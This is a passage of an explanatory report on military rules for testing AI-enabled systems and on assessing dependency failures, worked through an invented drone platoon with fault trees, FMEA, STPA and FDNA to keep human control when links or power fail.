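At index 1, the standard also requires engineers to analyse the code. This analysis could expose a fault like Patriot's clock error, but it reveals little about a neural network.

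The standard covers accidents, which it defines as unintended death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. A drone that loses its link and flies home has failed its mission but hasn't had an accident, so the standard doesn't cover that failure.

### Rules written for AI

The Pentagon's newer documents deal with AI directly. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) is a guidebook for the tests that engineers run during development. It treats human-machine teamwork and calibrated trust as critical subjects for testing. Trust is calibrated when people rely on software about as much as its performance deserves. To measure this, testers need poor data as well as good. If a detector performs much worse at dusk than at noon, for example, an officer should trust it much less at dusk, so the tests have to cover both conditions. The guidebook is advisory, and programme managers don't have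 to follow it.

The rules for operational testing have more force. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* describes a new instruction with five manuals, one of them for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must begin planning when the programme starts and consider risk as they plan. But practice lags behind the rules, and when DOT&E approved test plans in fiscal 2025, it often objected that survivability plans didn't cover the full chain of connected systems. GAO has made 13 recommendations for changing test policy, including more repeated testing, and the Pentagon fully accepted seven.

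Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published the first part in November 2024. JSP 936 is a binding directive that requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess each project's ethical risks. It puts into effect the ministry's five principles of 2022. One requires a clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life, and another requires regular reliability tests, particularly when a system learns or enters a new setting.

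International texts are less specific. NATO's 2021 AI principles state that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they don't explain how to do so when the communications link has failed. The non-binding 2024 *Blueprint for Action* from REAIM, a series of summits on military AI, calls for appropriate human involvement and safeguards against malfunctions.

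### Four questions for the rules

The three documents with the most force compare as follows:

| | Mission assurance policy | MIL-STD-882E | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must assessors trace shared suppliers? | In part: it covers supply chains for critical missions | Only as a common cause of accidents, if the contract includes that analysis | Apparently not across systems |
| Must someone test the fallbacks? | Assessors ask about them; a separate law requires tests of backup power | Someone must verify safety measures, but analysis or inspection can be enough | It requires proof of reliability, apparently with no separate test of fallbacks |
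| Does loss of human control get its own rating? | No: it rates harm to the mission | In part, through the degree of software control | No: it is one subject within the ethical assessment |
| Does a change of supplier or model trigger a new assessment? | Not by itself: reviews follow a schedule | A change of software does; a change of supplier alone does not | Regular review, with emphasis on learning and new settings |

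The biggest omission is in the first row. Each document covers one mission, one piece of equipment or one project at a time. Three project teams could each record a different software company as their supplier without discovering that all three companies rent the same data centre. Each assessment would be correct, but the armed force would still have a single point of failure. Somebody has to compare the records to find it, and none of the three documents clearly assigns that job to anyone.

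The rules on fallbacks are strongest for electricity, because Congress wrote a test into law. No equivalent law requires a headquarters to work for a day without its cloud or its AI model. The wording of MIL-STD-882E is also weaker than it looks, because it lets an engineer verify a backup by inspecting it, and even routine generator tests have missed faults on US bases.

Rating human control separately from mission success would change some decisions. For example, a drone that completes its attack after losing its link would score well on the mission but badly on control. An assessment under mission assurance policy would record only the success. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons addresses control through approval and testing rather than a separate rating.

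Fixed assessment schedules also work better for buildings than for AI models. The edition of Instruction 3020.45 in force in 2009 required an assessment of the most critical assets every three years. A model updated monthly would change 36 times in that period. MIL-STD-882E handles this better because it tells programme offices to consider changes in software, hardware and connections for as long as the system is in service. Even so, a company's terms, owner or supplier can change without any change to the software it delivers, as the dispute over Claude showed.

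### "Risk profile" in official documents

None of these documents uses "risk profile" to mean a record of one weapon's dependencies. In US government, the term formally means a ranked analysis of the risks to an agency's strategic objectives. The 2016 edition of Circular A-123, a White House budget office rule, told each federal agency to keep one and to record the severity of each risk before and after any response. An agency-wide profile might cover the loss of GPS in one line, which is not enough detail for a drone unit.

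The US standards institute NIST uses "profile" differently in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, where it means a description of how an organisation applies the framework in a particular setting, such as hiring. ISO Guide 73, the international vocabulary of risk management, defines a risk profile most broadly, as a "description of any set of risks".

The nearest equivalent for a single weapon is the hazard tracking system in MIL-STD-882E. It lists each hazard with its initial and target risk ratings, the measures chosen to reduce the risk, the evidence that they work, and the official who accepted the remaining risk. The nearest equivalent for a British project is the ethical risk assessment together with the safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to use. Neither the tracking system nor the safety case has a standard entry for how long a function lasts after something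 it depends on fails.

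## How to assess dependency failure in a risk profile

An assessor can build a risk profile for one weapon or unit in eight steps:

1. Define the least that the mission must achieve and the least control that people must keep.
2. Trace each function to its suppliers.
3. Look for causes of failure that several suppliers share.
4. Record how each input can fail, how soon somebody would notice, the holdover and the fallback.
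5. Estimate the effects on the mission and on human control separately.
6. Test the entries that matter most.
7. Set limits at which the crew must change or stop the mission.
8. Reassess after changes.

Four established methods help with these steps: fault trees, failure mode and effects analysis, STPA, and functional dependency network analysis. Each has gaps that another can partly fill.

### An invented drone platoon

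A hypothetical drone platoon watches a 10-kilometre stretch of road day and night and attacks enemy supply trucks on it. All numbers in this example are illustrative. Two reconnaissance drones take turns over the road and send video to a command vehicle, where a detection model marks possible trucks. An officer approves each attack. A strike drone can circle for three hours, and its onboard tracker can finish the approach to a target the officer has picked. The vehicle reaches the drones through a radio relay on a mast, with a satellite service as backup. A server at brigade headquarters supplies a list of schools, hospitals and other protected buildings.

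The commander begins with the mission, because a list of equipment doesn't show which losses matter. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2015) recommends the same order for cyber defence, ranking the missions before finding out which parts of the network they depend on. The platoon's minimum mission is to have a drone over the road for at least 45 minutes in every hour and to report a truck within five minutes of its arrival. The commander needs this minimum to judge how much damage the platoon can absorb. The textbook chapter *Network Operability and Tolerance Analyses* similarly measures a network's tolerance by whether the mission stays acceptably effective.

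Minimum control needs the same precision. McCarthy, who analysed the Tornado shootdown, lists four conditions for controlling any process: a goal, a way to act, feedback, and a model of what is happening. For the platoon's officer, the goal is to attack only permitted targets, the command link is the way to act, and the video is the feedback. The model is the officer's belief about where the drone is and what it will hit. The commander turns these conditions into standards that a tester can check:

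- The picture is no more than five seconds old when the officer approves an attack.
- A command to cancel reaches the drone within two seconds.
- A drone that has been out of contact for five minutes can no longer attack.

### Suppliers and shared causes

To trace a function's dependencies, the assessor finds out what the function needs, then what each of those things needs, and stops when going further wouldn't change any decision. Even a short chain of dependencies has many parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how a pilot's command to an uncrewed aircraft may pass through an embedded computer, a network switch, a radio transmitter, a satellite and a receiver. Each of these needs power, and most run software that needs updating.

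Military missions often depend on systems outside the armed forces. According to Breaking Defense, Pentagon cyber official John Garstka told a conference that three wargames with US combatant commands had revealed such dependencies. A problem at a private contractor or civilian utility could cause a mission to fail even when the military's own networks were secure. Garstka and his colleagues were using software called Dagger to map these dependencies, including the effects of a base losing outside power.

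The platoon's inventory lists two links from two companies. An engineer who visits the mast finds the satellite link's ground terminal in the same cabinet as the radio relay. Both run on grid power and share one two-hour battery if the grid fails.

A *fault tree* makes the consequence plain. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* describes it as a deductive method: the analyst starts with an unwanted event and works back to its causes, joining them with "and" and "or". For the loss of both links, the tree is

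(radio fault OR site power lost) AND (satellite fault OR site power lost),

which simplifies to

site power lost OR (radio fault AND satellite fault).

Here "site power lost" means that the grid has failed and the battery has run out. The simplified line contains the tree's *minimal cut sets*, which *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Overview*, from the engineering software company PTC, defines as the smallest combinations of events that cause the unwanted event. A cut set with only one event is a single point of failure, so the platoon has one at the mast.

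Suppose that each link has a 5% chance of failing during a mission. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%,

or one mission in 400. Now suppose that a fifth of each link's failures come from the shared power supply. The shared cause then has a 1% chance of occurring, and each link has about a 4% chance of failing for its own reasons. The chance of losing both becomes

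0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 1.16%,

or about one mission in 86. Neither link has become less reliable, but the platoon will lose both more than four times as often.

This calculation is a simple case of the beta-factor model, one of several models for shared failures that PTC's *Common Cause Analysis* lists. It helps the platoon decide what to buy. Better radios and terminals that halved the separate faults, from 4% to 2%, would lower the joint risk only to 1.04%. Halving the shared risk would lower the joint risk to 0.66%, and a second battery in another cabinet might achieve this for less money.

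A fault tree contains only the causes its analysts thought of. If nobody had visited the mast, the tree would have had two separate branches and given 0.25%, with nothing to suggest that the figure was wrong. An ordinary tree shows which events combine but not how long each takes, so it can't show whether the links fail before or after the drone lands.

### How each input fails

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst takes each part, lists the ways it can fail, and traces each failure to its effect on the whole system. For the platoon, every input needs at least four entries: absent, late, degraded and false.

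Assessing parts one at a time is also the method's weakness. In the platoon's first draft, the radio entry lists the satellite link as the backup, and the satellite link entry lists the radio. Each entry is correct for a fault in that part, but neither link can take over when the cabinet battery that powers both runs out.

The draft needs times as well as effects. The time that the crew has in hand is

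holdover − time to notice − time to start the fallback.

The mast's battery lasts 120 minutes. If an alarm tells the crew within five minutes that the grid has failed, and they need 30 minutes to bring up and start a spare generator, they have 85 minutes in hand. If the mast has no alarm, they notice only when both links drop. The answer is then

120 − 120 − 30 = −30,

which means half an hour without contact. A four-hour battery with no alarm would leave the same gap, two hours later. The alarm is therefore the better purchase, provided that it doesn't itself need the grid.

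A silent failure may go unnoticed indefinitely, so its entry in the risk profile needs a check that someone makes at fixed intervals, such as comparing a bridge in the video with its place on the map every ten minutes.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Some accidents happen even though the people and parts involved all do what they were meant to do. Leveson and Thomas describe a US Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft ahead, as the test plan required, and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to choose a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's path, so the software fired a live missile instead.

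STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, looks for accidents of this kind. The analyst states which losses are unacceptable, then draws the system as a set of controllers, showing who commands what and what information comes back. The next task is to find commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation. Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and the last task is to explain how each could happen:

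| How a command can be unsafe | Example in the platoon | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The officer doesn't cancel when an ambulance drives into view | The video has frozen, with no timestamp |
| Someone gives it when it is harmful | The officer approves an attack on a tractor | The model has labelled it a truck |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The command to cancel arrives after impact | Video is crowding the satellite link |
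| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Permission to attack stays valid after contact has ended | Nobody gave the permission a time limit |

The analyst must also consider commands that are correct but have no effect, for example because the drone's receiver has failed. For a commander worried about human control, this method is the most useful of the four, because the officer is part of the diagram and the missing or misleading information appears as a cause.

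Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They teach and promote the method, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. A presentation hosted by INCOSE, the systems engineers' association, claims more narrowly that FMEA also finds failures that make a system unreliable without making it unsafe. The platoon has to record these failures too, such as a drone that never takes off.

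STPA also has gaps. According to the handbook, the control diagram doesn't normally show how close parts are to one another, so the analysis could miss the shared cabinet. The method considers the worst case and assigns no probabilities. In a guide by VTT, a Finnish research centre, ranking the results is an extension to the four basic steps. Finding the scenarios also depends on the analyst. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure, partly because beginners get stuck and reviewers need a way to find what is missing.

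### Estimating partial effects

In a fault tree, a link usually either works or doesn't. Paul Garvey and Ariel Pinto introduced *functional dependency network analysis*, or FDNA, in 2009 to estimate what happens when a supplier gets worse without failing completely. Pinto, Tatar and Keskin (2020) set out the formula in *Cybersecurity Acquisition Framework Based on Risk Management*. Every supplier and every function has a level from 0 (useless) to 100 (fully working). If P_i is the supplier's level, the function's level is

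P_j = min(αP_i + 100(1 − α), P_i + β).

The first number, α, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the function depends on the supplier. The analyst sets it by asking users how well the function would work, on a scale of 0 to 100, with the supplier gone. If they answer 40, then 100(1 − α) = 40 and α is 0.6. (In the paper, an answer of 0 makes α equal to 0, but the paper's formula gives 1.) The second number, β, runs from 0 to 100 and limits how far the function's performance can exceed a failing supplier's. It represents the further decline when the supplier is out of action for a long time.

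Let the supplier be the platoon's live video and the function be finding trucks, with α = 0.6 and β = 30:

| Level of the video | First term | Second term | Level of truck-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| 40 | 64 | 70 | 64 |
| 25 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The first term determines the result when the video level is above 25, and the second determines it below that. If the minimum mission requires a level of 60, the video level can fall to about 33 before the platoon fails, because 0.6 × 33.3 + 40 = 60.

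Control needs a separate calculation. If the officer's understanding of the target depends entirely on the video (α = 1 and β = 0), it falls to 40 when the video does. The same fault leaves truck-finding above its minimum of 60 but reduces the officer's understanding by more than half.

The levels are judgements, so a level of 64 doesn't mean that the platoon finds 64% of the trucks. Pinto and colleagues say that the scale reflects users' expectations and needn't rise in step with any physical measurement. The formula also has no time variable, so a function with a two-hour battery gets the same result as one with no battery if their α and β are the same, and the holdover time has to come from the FMEA.

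The formula can also misrepresent backups. When a function has several suppliers, the published rule averages the first terms and takes the lowest of the second terms. Suppose the radio and the satellite link are two suppliers, each with α = 0.6 and β = 30, and the radio fails completely. The first terms average 70 and the lowest second term is 30, so the function falls to the lower value, 30. It would also fall to 30 if the radio were the only link, so the result shows no benefit from the backup.

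The analyst can avoid this by first combining the two links into one supplier with the level of the better link. *Consistent and Compatible Modelling of Cyber Intrusions and Incident Response* (2025) describes an industry standard for dependency modelling that does something similar. In the paper's example, a failed part does no harm where either of two parts is enough, but where both are necessary, a part working at 0.7 reduces everything above it to 0.7.

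False data should be assessed separately from missing data. Pinto and colleagues set α and β separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, then average them. In their sample values, a total loss of availability would leave a function at 70 and a total loss of integrity would leave it at 35, but the averaged values give 43. A planner who used only the average would overestimate the harm from missing data and underestimate the harm from false data. MITRE (2018), a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, extended FDNA to cover poor-quality data and to compare cleaning data on arrival with checking them before they are sent.

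For a unit as small as the platoon, a table on paper is enough. The formula becomes more useful in a large network, where a supplier three steps away may matter more than a nearby one. *Deriving Global Criticality Conditions from Local Dependencies Using Functional Dependency Network Analysis* (Servi and Garvey, 2017) extends the formula to find the critical nodes and links.

### Which function stops first

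Suppose that the grid fails just after a strike drone takes off. The backup battery keeps both links working for two hours, but the drone can fly for three. For the last hour, the drone can still attack and nobody can stop it. A bigger drone battery would make this worse, because a drone that could fly for four hours could act alone for two of them.

The platoon can close most of the gap by making the weapon function shut down first. The drone's permission to attack expires after five minutes unless the command vehicle renews it. When contact ends, the drone can attack unsupervised for at most five minutes instead of an hour, and then it flies home or to a safe landing area. This works even if nobody has noticed the power cut.

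A shorter permission would protect control better but end more attacks unnecessarily. If the lengths of ordinary dropouts are exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute, 37% last longer than one minute, but only 0.7% last longer than five. The commander also has to accept that an enemy can end an attack by jamming both links for five minutes.

The crew can remove the remaining five minutes by recalling the drone while the links still work. To do so, they need a reliable figure for the battery, which the label doesn't provide.

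### Tests and limits

The platoon cuts the grid supply at the mast on five different days without warning the crew. The battery lasts 124, 121, 118, 109 and 97 minutes, with the shortest time on the coldest day, so the commander plans for 90 minutes, not two hours. A test that switched off only the radio relay would have shown the satellite link taking over perfectly, but not how long the battery lasts.

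Five tests are enough to show that the label is optimistic, but they reveal little about rare faults. If a generator starts five times out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. After 20 straight successes, the upper limit is 14%. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 starts without a failure, so most small units will never be able to demonstrate a rate that low with their own tests.

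People need testing as well. Suppose that three crews take 8, 15 and 70 seconds to notice a frozen picture in a simulator. A limit based on the 31-second average would fail with one of the three crews. The commander should plan for the slowest crew or, better, put a timestamp on the screen and repeat the test.

These results give the platoon its recall time. A strike drone needs 20 minutes to fly home, and the commander wants a ten-minute reserve, so the last safe moment to recall it is

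90 − 20 − 10 = 60 minutes

after the grid fails. With the alarm working, the generator should be running after 35 minutes, which leaves the crew 25 minutes to deal with trouble. The platoon writes this limit down with the others:

- If the mast has run on its battery for 60 minutes, recall every strike drone.
- If only one link works, keep watching the road but launch no more strike drones.
- If the map and the video disagree by more than 100 metres, approve nothing on that drone's coordinates.
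- If the list of protected buildings is more than 24 hours old, call brigade before each approval.

Each limit has a number that someone can read and an action that the crew can take without discussion. The platoon should also record who may override a limit, because an officer with a truck in view will want to, sometimes for good reason.

### The completed profile

| Failure | Time to notice | Holdover | Fallback | Mission effect | Control effect | Quality of evidence |
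|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mast loses grid power | 5 minutes, by alarm | 90 minutes | Generator, ready in 30 minutes | None if the generator starts; otherwise the mission stops | None if the crew recalls the drones in time; otherwise up to 5 minutes unsupervised | Good for the battery (5 tests), weak for the generator (5 starts) |
| An enemy jams the radio | 10 seconds | None | Satellite link | Less video, but above the minimum | The officer can still cancel; pictures arrive later | Fair: a trial against a weaker jammer than the enemy's |
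| Satellite navigation gives a false position | 10 minutes with landmark checks, perhaps never without | None | Landmarks and inertial sensors | Attacks miss | The officer approves one place and the drone hits another | Weak: a simulator only |
| The model misses trucks at dusk | Perhaps never | None | Staff watch the video themselves | Below the minimum until staff take over | The officer can still approve and cancel, but has less time for each decision | Fair: the platoon's own recorded images |
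| Brigade's server is out of reach | At once | 24 hours, on a stored list | A radio call to brigade | Slower approvals | The officer may not know that a building has become a school | Weak: staff judgement |
| The satellite company restricts its service | Minutes | None | Radio, within its range | No attacks beyond radio range | None while the radio works | Fair: other units' reports, no test |

The separate columns prevent a good mission result from hiding a loss of control. If brigade's server is out of reach, the platoon may attack as many trucks as before, so a report of trucks destroyed would show no problem. In the dusk entry, the mission suffers more. If the mission scored 90 and control scored 20, the average would be 55, the same as for two moderate problems, and the commander could not tell from it what to fix.

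When the evidence about a failure is weak, the risk could still be high, which is a reason to test it. The profile rates false positions as having weak evidence, a serious effect on control and a long time to notice, so the platoon should test them next. In the simulator, it can alter the recorded position and time how long each crew takes to object, then repeat the exercise with tired crews.

The profile should also give a date for each piece of evidence. Battery results may stay valid for a year, but a jamming trial can go out of date within months, as radios do in Ukraine. Assessors should reopen the profile immediately after a new version of the model, a move to another mast, new terms from the satellite company, or the first snow. A U.S. Air Force instruction for one of its test complexes similarly requires officials to reassess and accept the risks again when a system changes.

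Some changes require reassessing only part of the profile. After a model update, the platoon can rerun the dusk images in an afternoon and keep the existing battery entry. If the supplier changes, the platoon has to trace the path again, because the new company may use the same mast or rent the same data centre as the old one.

### The objection that the probabilities are guesswork

A sceptic could accept the table but reject the 5% and the 1.16%, because an enemy chooses when and how to jam. It waits for an important attack, looks for the shared cabinet, and changes its method once the platoon has adapted. Last month's failure rate may therefore be a poor guide to tomorrow's.

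Estimates of failure rates can be badly wrong even without an enemy. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to clear the smoke, but the same malfunction had cut its power. MIL-STD-882 recognises that past records can't supply a failure rate for software.

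Abandoning probability estimates has also gone badly. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) says that a calculation showing an unacceptably low probability of mission success discouraged the agency from doing more. NASA relied on FMEA and other methods without probabilities until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, then began to use probabilities again. This doesn't prove that a calculation would have saved Challenger, but it does show that NASA dropped a method because it disliked the answer.

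Assessors can rely less on probabilities by using scenarios, which don't require them. For example, an assessor can suppose that an enemy jams the radio and cuts the grid in the same hour, then work out what a platoon would lose and when. Some scenarios should assume that the enemy knows the fallback, since an opponent who has watched the platoon switch to its satellite link will probably attack that link next.

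When an assessment must include a number, a range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure. If none of the link failures are shared, the platoon loses both links in 0.25% of missions (one in 400). If half are shared, the figure is about 2.6%, and if all are, it is 5% (one in 20). A permission that expires is worth having at either end of this range, because it costs little and without it nobody could stop an armed drone that had lost both links. The case for a second mast depends on the figure, so the platoon should inspect the site before debating the budget. MITRE's Robust Network Analysis tool, which is built on FDNA, measures the effect of such "known unknowns" in larger networks.

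Tested time limits depend least on guessing about the enemy. An enemy can choose when to cut the power, but a healthy battery will still run the cabinet for about 90 minutes. (The enemy can also blow up the cabinet, which is why the drone's permission has to expire without any signal from the ground.)

Scenarios are more useful for setting limits than for dividing a budget. A list of them can grow without end, and an army can't use it to decide whether to spend its next million on batteries or radios. For ordinary wear and accidents, where records exist, probabilities remain the best guide. Probabilities for an enemy's choices are largely guesswork, so assessors should mark any such figure in the profile as an assumption.

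### Where to start with other systems

The platoon's profile won't fit other systems, but the evidence from tests, accidents and wars suggests where an assessor should look first:

| System | Likely critical for the mission | Likely critical for control | Shared cause to look for first | Most useful evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Command link, video, position | The same link, and a recent picture | One relay, satellite company or power supply behind both links | Drone-boat tests; Starlink limits in Ukraine |
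| Onboard-guided drone | A clear view of a kind the model has trained on, onboard power, a way to reach the area | Correct information at launch, a working clock, any link in the final approach | One camera used for both navigation and tracking | Laboratory tests; few reliable counts from combat |
| Air defence battery | Radar, power, accurate time | Identification codes, the wider air picture, time to decide | One data link that delivers both the codes and the air picture | The Patriot investigations |
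| Targeting software | Computing, network, current data, access to the model | The age and source of each record, an independent view of the target, staff time | One cloud control plane or model supplier behind several tools | Gulf data centre losses; the preliminary inquiry into the Minab strike |

An air defence battery has the least time. If its crew has only a minute to decide, as in the Tornado shootdown, assessors should not count a fallback that takes five minutes.

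Targeting software allows more time but gives fewer signs of trouble. A headquarters can often wait ten minutes for a server to restart, but waiting won't fix a wrong record that nobody has noticed. The assessor should therefore start with the oldest records and find out who last compared them with a recent picture.
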